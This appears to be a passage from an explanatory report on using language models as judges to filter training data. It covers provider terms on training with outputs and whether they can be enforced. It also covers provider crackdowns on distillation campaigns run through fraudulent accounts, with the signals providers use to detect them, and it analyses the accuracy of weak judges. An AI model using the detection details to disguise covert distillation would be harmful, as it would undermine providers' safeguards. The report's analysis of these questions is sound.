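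A developer could also buy verdicts on 5,000 pairs, train a small classifier to predict them and use it to judge the other 45,000. The verdicts are then training targets, but OpenAI's exception for classifiers should cover this step as long as the developer keeps the classifier in-house. It is less clear whether the developer may then use the classifier to choose data for a competing assistant. The exception permits customers to develop the classifier but has no wording on how they may use it afterwards. If it covered this use too, anyone could avoid the ban by training a classifier on the judge's verdicts and using it to filter the assistant's data, so a developer shouldn't rely on that reading.

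The exception also ends if the developer releases the classifier. Releasing it would break the agreement if a judge model competes with OpenAI's products, which is debatable. OpenAI doesn't sell a product called a judge, but customers do pay to use its models as judges.

Anthropic's two rules aren't redundant, because a company that reuses old verdicts may break only one of them. Suppose a company has Claude check the quality of its customer support and, a year later, uses the stored verdicts to pick training data for a rival model. Section D.4 may not apply, because the company didn't originally access the service to train anything. The Usage Policy does apply, because it restricts how customers use outputs, not only why they requested them. OpenAI's clause also covers later use.

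Verdicts are easiest to defend when they only measure a finished model. If a developer has GPT-6.2 Astra compare two models and publishes the result, nobody has used the verdicts to develop a model. But using the results to decide which version to release or what to fix in the next one is part of development.

Google has a much stricter rule for answers that Gemini writes with Google Search results, a feature a developer might use to get more accurate verdicts. Customers may not "train on, or otherwise learn from" these answers, even for a model that doesn't compete. They also may not cache or analyse the answers, and may show them only to the user who submitted the prompt. A filter that stores such verdicts and uses them in training plainly breaks this rule. A developer can instead find the reference text some other way and paste it into the prompt, after checking that its owner permits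 the use.

### Who counts as a competitor

None of the three companies defines "compete" in these clauses. All three apply the word to a model or product rather than a type of customer, so a university or charity is not automatically exempt. Under this wording, it also makes no difference whether the developer charges for the model.

A company that sells a general-purpose assistant competes with all three. A shop that trains a model to answer questions about its own deliveries is a harder case. The model doesn't obviously compete with ChatGPT, but it may replace calls the shop would otherwise buy from OpenAI. Under Anthropic's help page, the shop's model might count as one designed for open-ended text generation. Even if it doesn't, the shop has to consider the Usage Policy, which isn't limited to competing models.

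An academic group that trains an 8-billion-parameter model for an experiment and publishes only a paper has a good argument that the model doesn't compete with the provider, because nobody else can use it. The argument weakens if the group releases the model. The rest of the terms offer researchers little help. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They found that terms are often highly specific and vague at the same time, which leaves researchers guessing at what the company intended.

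A free model can compete more directly than a closed one, because any hosting company can sell access to it. Open-model projects may overlook this and assume they are safe because they give their models away. If a project used GPT-6.2 Astra's verdicts to train a general-purpose model and then gave it away, OpenAI would have a strong case that the model competes with its own.

Section D.4 also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model. A project that publishes Claude's verdicts as a dataset and advertises it for training assistants is very likely providing such support.

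Unclear wording also may not work in a developer's favour. Courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, but under Anthropic's Commercial Terms, neither side counts as the drafter. It is safer to get written permission before buying the verdicts, with a request that describes the generator, how the verdicts will affect training and who will be able to use the trained model. A sales team's answer that "evaluation is fine" wouldn't cover using the verdicts to choose training data.

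OpenAI and Anthropic can also change their terms, generally with 30 days' notice for changes that matter to customers. Anthropic promises not to apply changes retroactively. A developer should therefore keep a copy of the terms that applied when the judging took place, along with any written permission.

### What a breach can cost

For many companies, losing access would be the most serious consequence. OpenAI may suspend a customer who breaks the agreement. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking section D.4, and under the Usage Policy it may act on a suspicion. If a company runs its main product on the same account, a suspension over a $1,400 filtering job could take that product offline. Anthropic accepts no liability for what a customer loses through a suspension.

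OpenAI commits to working with the customer to restore access once the problem is resolved, and either side may end the agreement if the other doesn't cure a material breach within 30 days of written notice. But neither company explains how a customer who has already trained a model on the verdicts could cure the breach. Deleting the verdicts wouldn't remove their effect on the model, so a provider might insist that the developer stop using the model.

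If OpenAI ends the agreement, the customer immediately owes any unpaid part of its minimum spending commitment. OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination, but it may keep inputs and outputs that broke the restrictions, so it could still have the record of 50,000 judged pairs when a dispute begins.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also exposes the customer to larger claims for damages. Normally neither side has to compensate the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits. A customer who breaks the restrictions loses this protection, so OpenAI could try to claim profits it lost to a rival model. The rule also appears in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* and in the government version of April 2026.

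A separate cap still limits a customer's total liability to what they paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. The cap would be $1,400 for the developer in the running example if they bought only the batch job with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $5 million for a company that spends that much on OpenAI's services each year.

But the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that a developer who knew about the clause and trained a rival model anyway acted wilfully. So the low cap is most useful to someone who broke the rule by mistake, for example because they thought their model didn't compete.

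Anthropic's terms are milder on this point. Customers who break section D.4 keep both protections, so they don't owe lost profits and their liability is capped at 12 months of fees. But if a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's prohibited use, the customer has to defend Anthropic and cover the judgment, with no cap. Both companies can also seek a court order to stop the use, though the clauses might not hold up in court.

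### Licences for open-weight judges

A developer who downloads an open-weight judge and runs it on their own machines has no service contract with its maker, so the model's licence determines what they may do with the verdicts. If they rent the same judge from a hosting company, they must also comply with the host's terms. This applies even when the host is the company that made the model, because a permissive licence for the weights doesn't cancel the terms of the company's API.

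MIT and Apache 2.0 are the simplest licences for a judge model. Both are general software licences that predate large language models, and neither restricts how people use a model's outputs. A developer who runs a judge under either licence doesn't need to decide whether a verdict counts as training text or whether the new model competes with the judge.

Other licences come from the model's maker and may deal with outputs directly. The licence can differ between versions or sizes in the same model family, so the developer has to read the one that came with the exact weights they downloaded.

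One kind of licence requires developers to name the source model if they use its outputs to build another. It may be unclear whether using a judge's verdicts to choose training data counts, but the developer can avoid the question by crediting the judge as the licence requires, which is usually easy. The main drawback is that a company may not want another company's brand on its own model.

The other kind limits the use of outputs to improve other models. The argument that a verdict isn't training text is weakest here, because "improve" is broader than "train". A filter is meant to make the trained model better, so a developer whose filter works has used the judge's outputs to improve another model. If a licence has such a clause and no exception that fits, running the judge on one's own machines doesn't avoid the restriction.

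## How the terms are enforced, and whether they would hold up

Providers enforce their terms mostly by closing accounts. As of December 2026, none appears to have sued a customer for training a model on its outputs, including a judge's verdicts, so no court has settled what the clauses mean. The best evidence of how a provider regards the use of its model as a judge is what Anthropic has published about the accounts it closed.

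### Anthropic treats grading as distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the case closest to the running example. In February, the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the smallest share, over 150,000 exchanges, to DeepSeek, and said that DeepSeek's uses included grading tasks that made Claude serve as a *reward model*, which scores a model's answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely.

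Anthropic counts buying grades to train a rival model as distillation, even though the grades aren't text for the rival to imitate. This weakens a developer's argument that a verdict isn't training data. But DeepSeek also had Claude write out reasoning to train on, and it used fake accounts from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Anthropic would have closed those accounts even without the grading, and it didn't publish how many of the exchanges were grading tasks.

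Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two uses even closer to a revision filter. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude judge model outputs and score and filter training data. Xiaomi had it judge the quality of some answers. Judging was again only one of several uses. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi over 20 days, compared with 151 million to Alibaba between May and July.

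The same report defines *illicit distillation* as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorization. A developer who uses an account in their own name to have the model judge 50,000 pairs isn't acting covertly. They may still be breaking the contract, but Anthropic hasn't described a case like theirs.

The accused companies have said little in public. None of the first three had responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, after Anthropic accused it too. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese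 competitors. SenseTime was later one of the seven developers in Anthropic's September report. According to *AI's Copyright Boomerang*, a newsletter article, the Chinese embassy called such accusations "baseless".

Outsiders can't check the account records behind Anthropic's claims, but a Reuters review gives them some support. The review, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on American models' output.

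### Why an honest judging job looks suspicious

In February, Anthropic named three signs of a distillation attack: a huge volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. A revision filter has all three. The running example sends 100,000 requests for one narrow task, and each opens with the same 1,200 tokens of instructions, a layout that qualifies for the caching discount. Each request also contains a prompt and two candidate answers, which are what a developer needs for preference training.

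The volume is also large enough to notice. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentioned a 100,000-query attack on Gemini that Google had cited. If the developer in the running example takes five votes on each of four criteria, the job grows to 2 million calls, about 13 times the total Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in February. Besides costing money, repeated votes may therefore attract attention.

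Asking the judge to reason before it answers could add to the suspicion. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect prompts that draw out step-by-step reasoning for use as training data. A judge prompt that asks for an explanation of each choice might resemble such a prompt, even if the developer throws the explanations away.

An honest customer differs from the accused labs mainly in who they are and how they get access. Anthropic also looks for coordinated activity across many accounts and for signs that a customer is in an unsupported country. A developer should therefore run the whole job from one account in their own name, even if rate limits make it slow. Splitting the job across several accounts to finish sooner would look like coordination to the provider. Anthropic may also ask customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that don't.

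A provider can know who a customer is and still not know what the verdicts are for, because a request to compare two answers looks the same whether the developer is choosing training data or measuring a finished model. The provider may miss a real breach, or suspect a customer who is only running an evaluation. Anthropic's February announcement gives no figure for how often its classifiers flag legitimate customers, so a developer can't confidently estimate the risk of being wrongly flagged.

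Some of the defences affect every customer. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. As a result, a developer who wants to know why the judge kept a bad revision sees only a summary. The developer can still ask for an explanation in the answer itself, at the usual price for output.

### What providers and governments have done

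In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had also cut off an American rival, OpenAI, from Claude. Anthropic's stated reason was that OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

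That exception matches the distinction between measuring a finished model and helping to build one. A developer who uses Claude to compare two released models can cite the exception as evidence of what Anthropic tolerates, but it offers little help to one who uses Claude to choose training data. It was also a concession to one company, so other customers can't assume it applies to them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). Nobody has reported that they share the names of ordinary customers who broke a clause, but a developer who loses one account over a filtering job can't be sure that the other providers won't hear of it.

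The US government has supported the providers, mostly with warnings. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo in April about mostly China-based campaigns to copy American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. It names six companies and describes their conduct as a violation of the providers' terms of use.

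No formal penalties had followed by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, noted that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to the companies on it. The blocks may still have had some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in November that tighter defences at OpenAI and Anthropic and new limits on access to overseas data centres were delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The report doesn't separate the two causes, and the limits on computing may matter more.

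All of this concerns large foreign campaigns, so it adds little direct legal risk for a developer in the United States or Europe who pays for their own judging calls. But it gives providers a reason to look more closely at any customer whose traffic resembles those campaigns.

### Would a US court enforce the clauses?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) give the fullest argument that the terms might not hold up. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, found that model makers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought money or a court order for a breach of such terms. They think there is good reason for this, since the terms may not be enforceable.

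**Copyright.** A copyright owner can act against anyone who copies a work, even someone who never agreed to any terms. But Henderson and Lemley see little basis for a provider to claim copyright in its model's outputs. US copyright protects human authorship, and providers generally disclaim ownership of outputs or transfer their rights to the customer. The claim is even weaker for a verdict, because a single letter would be too short to protect even if a person had written it.

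They also doubt that copyright covers a model's weights, which a court might regard as purely functional. If the maker of an open-weight judge has no copyright in the weights, it has much less to license, and its ability to enforce a restriction on using the judge's outputs may depend on whether the developer agreed to it as a contract.

A provider doesn't need copyright to enforce its terms as a contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce website terms that a visitor never clearly accepted, but that defence is unlikely to help a company that signed up for an account and paid for 100,000 calls. Outsiders have a better defence, because a contract generally binds only the parties to it. Someone who has no agreement with Anthropic and trains on a public dataset of Claude's verdicts hasn't broken a contract, though the customer who published the dataset may have.

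Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Otherwise, a company could use a standard contract to control material that Congress left free to copy. Pre-emption is Henderson and Lemley's most serious objection to the training clauses, but courts disagree about how far it goes.

US appeals courts have disagreed about whether a contract can restrict the use of material when the party enforcing it doesn't hold the copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone database, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court rejected a contract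 claim by the lyrics site Genius, whose terms forbade visitors to copy its transcriptions for commercial use. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was too similar to a copyright claim to proceed.

A court might or might not enforce a training clause, depending on where the provider sues. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be less likely to be enforced than clauses against harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation.

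Their argument may be less useful to a developer who buys verdicts than to one who copies answers, though, because the closer a claim is to a complaint about copying, the easier it is to argue that copyright law overrides it. In the running example, the developer copies none of the judge's text into the training set. This helps the developer argue that they haven't trained on the judge's output, but it also helps the provider argue that its claim isn't really a copyright claim. Anthropic's section D.4 and Google's clause are also harder to attack in this way than OpenAI's, because they don't depend on outputs.

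Even if a clause is valid, a provider seeking damages has to show what the breach cost it. The developer has already paid for the calls, so the main loss would be sales lost to the rival model, and the provider would find it very hard to prove how many of those resulted from 50,000 keep-or-drop decisions. A court order to stop using the model might be worth more to the provider than damages.

Henderson and Lemley think two other federal laws offer providers limited help. One forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and the other forbids unauthorised access to computers. Neither obviously covers a customer who uses their own account in the ordinary way. Lawyers have also considered trade-secret law. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that someone can distil a model through its API without stealing its weights. US trade-secret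 law generally allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, so a provider would have a stronger claim against a lab that used false identities than against an honest customer.

### The providers' case

Providers can answer that they may choose the terms on which they sell their service. A business customer can read the clause before paying and buy from someone else. Providers also spend heavily on training, and Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire the same capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. If courts refused to enforce any limit, providers might protect themselves by restricting access for everyone.

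Anthropic's other argument is that a model distilled from Claude is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It found in its own research that distillation from a frontier model can help the new model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Henderson and Lemley accept that model makers would have fewer tools against misuse if the terms were unenforceable. They would rather have legislators decide which uses are harmful, because private terms also discourage honest research and limit competition.

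The argument about cost applies to judging to some extent, since the developer benefits from a strong model's judgment without having trained one. The safety argument applies less well, because Anthropic's finding is about models trained on Claude's answers, while a filter only selects from what the generator could already write. In the warfarin example, the judge's verdict makes the trained model safer.

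### Can labs that train on public text forbid training on theirs?

Many critics object to the clauses because providers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. In discussing Anthropic's February complaint, Fortune (2026) pointed to the $1.5 billion the company paid to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. According to TechRound, Elon Musk mocked Anthropic over the same settlement. Two months after the complaint, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" used outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok. *AI's Copyright Boomerang* reports that he said AI companies generally do this.

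*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) makes the same objection to the US government. On September 1, the Justice Department filed a brief in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use, which requires no permission from the owner. About a week later, the security agencies published their advisory condemning Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. Klaassen argues that the government can't consistently hold both positions.

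A provider can perhaps legally claim fair use for its own training data while barring customers from training on its outputs. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, and the providers' case against their customers is mainly about contracts. API customers had an agreement with the lab, whereas authors whose books ended up in a training set usually did not. The accused Chinese labs also allegedly used false identities, which would be wrong whatever one thinks about training data.

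But this reply doesn't fully answer the critics. Many websites have terms that forbid automated copying, and a lab that ignored those terms is in a weak position to insist that its own are binding. The dispute may also make providers reluctant to sue. A provider that has argued in court that training on other people's text benefits the public would have to explain why training on its model's text should be forbidden. It would also risk a ruling that the clause is void for all its customers.

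### The risk that doesn't depend on a court

The legal risk of an ordinary filtering job therefore looks modest, though it is larger for a company whose product takes sales from the provider. The practical risk is that a provider can close an account without proving anything in court. Even if Henderson and Lemley are right about every clause, a developer can't easily use their argument to make a provider restore access.

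Closing accounts works poorly against the labs that providers most want to stop. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. A developer who doesn't hide their identity has no spare accounts to switch to, so a ban hurts them more.

The harm from a suspension depends on what else the customer uses the account for. Suppose the filtering job has a 1% chance of getting a company suspended, and a suspension would cost it $500,000 in lost business. The expected loss is $5,000, more than three times the $1,400 that the job costs with GPT-6.2 Astra in batch mode. Both inputs are guesses, but a company whose main product depends on the same provider should make its own estimate before it sends the first batch. A research group that uses the account only for filtering would, if suspended halfway through the job, have to find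 a new judge for the remaining 25,000 pairs and check it against the old one.

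## When the judge is weaker than the model it assesses

The outside judges with the lowest prices and the fewest contractual restrictions are often small open-weight models, so a developer with a strong generator may find that every judge it can use is weaker than the generator. Such a judge will drop some good revisions and keep some bad ones. It can still be useful, depending on how often it makes each mistake and what share of the revisions were good before filtering.

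### Purity and yield

Let $p$ be the share of revisions that really improve on their drafts. The *true accept rate* $t$ is how often the judge keeps a good revision, and the *false accept rate* $f$ is how often it keeps a bad one. The *yield* is the share of all revisions that the judge keeps, and the *purity* is the share of kept revisions that are good:

$$\text{yield} = pt + (1-p)f \qquad\qquad \text{purity} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

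Dividing the good revisions in the kept set by the bad ones gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

If the judge keeps a fraction $t$ of good revisions and a fraction $f$ of bad ones, filtering multiplies the ratio of good to bad revisions by $t/f$, so it raises purity only if $t$ is greater than $f$. A judge that keeps 70% of revisions at random has $t = f = 0.7$, so it discards 30% of the data without changing purity. If $f$ is greater than $t$, the developer would do better with no filter.

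The table shows four invented cases. The last column is the number of good revisions the judge drops for every bad one it removes.

| Judge | $p$ | $t$ | $f$ | Purity | Yield | Good dropped per bad removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outside judge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 88.9% | 72% | 1.3 |
| Same judge, better generator | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 97.4% | 78% | 6.3 |
| Weaker judge, better generator | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 95.7% | 69.5% | 14 |
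| Lenient self-judge | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 81.7% | 93% | 1.3 |

In the running example, a generator with $p = 0.80$ writes 40,000 good revisions and 10,000 bad ones. The weak outside judge keeps 32,000 of the good and 4,000 of the bad. The self-judge keeps 38,000 of the good and 8,500 of the bad, so the share of good revisions is barely higher than with no filter. A weak outside judge can therefore produce a cleaner set than a self-judge that favours its own work, even though it rejects more good revisions.

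A weak judge becomes less useful as the generator improves. At $p = 0.95$, only 2,500 revisions are bad. The judge in the third row removes 1,000 of them but also discards 14,250 good ones. This raises purity by less than one percentage point, which few developers would consider worth the loss.

The developer can replace the lost data by paying for more revisions. To keep 50,000 at a yield of 72%, it needs to generate about 69,400. At the illustrative prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, the extra 19,400 cost about $530 to write and $680 to judge. Low purity is harder to fix, particularly in preference training, where every bad revision that passes the filter swaps the labels of a pair. The weak outside judge mislabels 11% of the pairs this way, and the self-judge 18%.

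### Why an agreement rate isn't enough

Studies often report a judge's overall agreement with people, which doesn't separate wrongly accepted answers from wrongly rejected ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, reports both for one judge. Human raters found 72% of the answers correct. The judge accepted 85% of those and only 3% of the incorrect ones. Used as a filter, it would raise the share of correct answers from 72% to 98.6%.

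The judge's overall agreement with the raters was 88.3%. Another judge could have the same agreement but make the opposite mistakes, rejecting almost no correct answers and accepting 39% of the incorrect ones, and its purity would be 86.8%. A developer who saw only the agreement rates would think the two judges were equally good.

Both rates also depend on what the raters count as correct. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* tended to reject accurate but underspecified answers, which the human raters accepted. The raters in *Judging the Judges* (2024), another comparison of judges with people, had to mark underspecified answers as incorrect, such as "December" when the reference answer was "December 20". Under that rule, some of the false rejections in *Beyond Case Law* would have counted as correct.

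A developer can estimate $t$ and $f$ by having people label a sample, but $f$ is hard to estimate precisely when the generator is good. Of 500 labelled revisions at $p = 0.95$, only about 25 are bad. If the judge accepts 10 of those 25, $f$ could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6. With $t = 0.7$, the filter could therefore be useful or nearly worthless. It would make sense to have people look for more bad revisions before judging the whole set.

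With decent estimates of both rates, the developer can work backwards from the yield to the quality of the generator:

$$p = \frac{\text{yield} - f}{t - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a classical correction for measurement error. It becomes unreliable when the judge is poor. With $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.6$, an error of one percentage point in the yield moves the estimate of $p$ by ten percentage points. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address this by estimating the failure rate and both judge error rates together, while confining the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. Their method did better still when they split the items by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately for each group, cutting the mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the strongest alternative. This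 improvement is consistent with a judge's error rates varying across items.

### A weak judge fails on the hard questions

The formulas treat $t$ and $f$ as fixed, but a judge makes more mistakes on some questions than on others. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges do worse on questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Experts marked the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part was wrong.

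Five of the six models also served as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge was given one correct and one incorrect answer, in both orders. The team measured the judges' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They then separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert's answer shown | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, expert's answer shown |
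|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. Agreement recovered almost completely for the better judges once they saw a correct answer, so the problem was mostly their lack of knowledge rather than answers that were harder to assess. The models are from 2024, and newer ones can answer more of these questions, but there's no obvious reason why the pattern would disappear on questions the newer ones can't answer.

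Krumdick and colleagues paired answers from two different models and made sure exactly one was right, which they acknowledge can make judging fairly easy. Filtering revisions may be harder for a judge, because a draft and its revision come from the same model and may differ by a single sentence.

These results mean that a judge's average accuracy overstates how well it filters. The generator's remaining mistakes are mostly on hard prompts, which a weaker judge probably can't answer either. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of bad revisions on prompts it can answer and 70% on prompts it can't. If it can answer 30% of the prompts that the generator gets wrong, $f$ is 0.52. If the generator improves until the judge can answer only 10% of them, $f$ rises to 0.64, although the judge hasn't changed. Developers should therefore retest the judge when the generator improves.

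### Judges lean towards accepting

A judge that can't work out the answer still has to give a verdict, and it probably bases that verdict on how plausible the text sounds. The bad warfarin revision is fluent and reassuring, and it ends with sensible-sounding advice. A judge that has never learned about the interaction has little basis for rejecting it.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this leniency in 11 judges on 21 tasks. Three smaller models, Ministral 8B and two versions of Llama 3.1, wrote the answers, and the judges marked them one at a time as correct or incorrect. All 11 judges marked too many as correct, by an average of from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which judges without a reference answer tended to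 give wrong answers too much credit.

Lin and colleagues found a weaker link than Krumdick and colleagues did between knowing the answer to a question and judging other models' answers to it. Their judges also scored much higher on questions they had answered correctly. On MMLU Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 on those questions and 33 on the rest (on a scale to 100 that combines precision and recall). But the questions a judge answered correctly tended to be easy for other models too, so most of the answers it judged on them were correct, and a judge biased towards "correct" scores well on correct answers. After Lin and colleagues controlled for this, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it well was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5.

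Leniency can't explain the pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues, because each of their pairs had one right and one wrong answer. The two studies are compatible if knowing the answer helps a judge but the judge doesn't always use that knowledge. Lin and colleagues found that even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60 on wrong answers from MMLU Pro to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

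One remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before comparing the candidates with it. Lin and colleagues found that this tied judging ability much more closely to answering ability. On MMLU Pro, it improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half the questions. But it can make a weak judge's verdicts worse. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own answers as a reference, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly. The developer would pay for an extra answer per prompt and get worse verdicts on the prompts where the filter matters most.

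Borrowed reference answers need checking too. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the older benchmark's 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or had faulty reasoning. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, because judges rejected correct answers that didn't match it.

### When no one can look up the answer

Many revisions can't be checked against a known answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied an extreme case, choosing the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other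 experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%, where 50% is chance. Fable 5 was newer and stronger than the model that wrote the proposals, so the difficulty lies in the task and would remain even with a judge stronger than the generator.

As a rough guide to the effect of such accuracy, suppose a judge picks the better text 60% of the time, whether that is the draft or the revision, so $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$. At $p = 0.80$, purity rises to 85.7%, but the filter keeps only 56% of the revisions. A judge that matched the researchers' 77% would reach a purity of 93.1% and keep 66%.

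Baig and colleagues also looked for the causes of the models' mistakes, and two causes would affect a revision filter. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. This reduced their accuracy most when both proposals responded to the same prompt, as a draft and its revision always do. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs. Most revisions can't be judged without the prompt, because the judge has to know what the user asked.

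Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. No other model that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. A judge truly below chance would have $f$ greater than $t$ and would lower purity. With only 92 pairs, though, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

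The human benchmark also has a weakness. When the summary appeared on the forum LessWrong as *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, three for each of five prompts, which is six minutes per proposal. Their first, independent judgments agreed only 53% of the time, so part of what the models fail to predict may be noise.

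### A theorem about evaluation

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no better than the model it assesses can at most double the value of a developer's human labels. This well-known result appears to rule out weak judges altogether.

The theorem is about measuring a model's average score. A developer has a small number of items with true scores from people and a very large number with scores from a judge. The judge's scores are biased, so the developer uses the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues asked how much more precise this makes the estimate, compared with using the human labels alone. They showed that no unbiased method can gain more than the factor

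$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the assessed model succeeds. The factor is then at most 2, so 500 human labels plus any number of verdicts are worth no more than 1,000 human labels.

The proof assumes that scores are right or wrong, that items are sampled uniformly and that the method treats the judge as a black box. The team also proved a similar limit for graded scores with the most common correction method. Comparing the judge with the model makes sense only if judging an item is about as hard as answering it. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor usually stayed well below 2. With right-or-wrong scores, it exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged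 the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

None of this limits a filter, which has to sort revisions into better and worse and can do so usefully without giving a precise average. The first judge in the table of invented cases agrees with the truth 76% of the time, and the generator succeeds 80% of the time, so the theorem applies. The judge's $\rho^2$ is 0.127, so adding its verdicts to 500 human labels gives about the same precision as 570 human labels alone. It is of little use as an evaluator, but as a filter it cuts the share of bad revisions from 20% to 11%.

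The theorem does limit how many human labels a developer can save when *checking* a filter. Estimating the purity of the kept set is an evaluation, and verdicts from a second weak judge can replace at most half of the human labels it needs.

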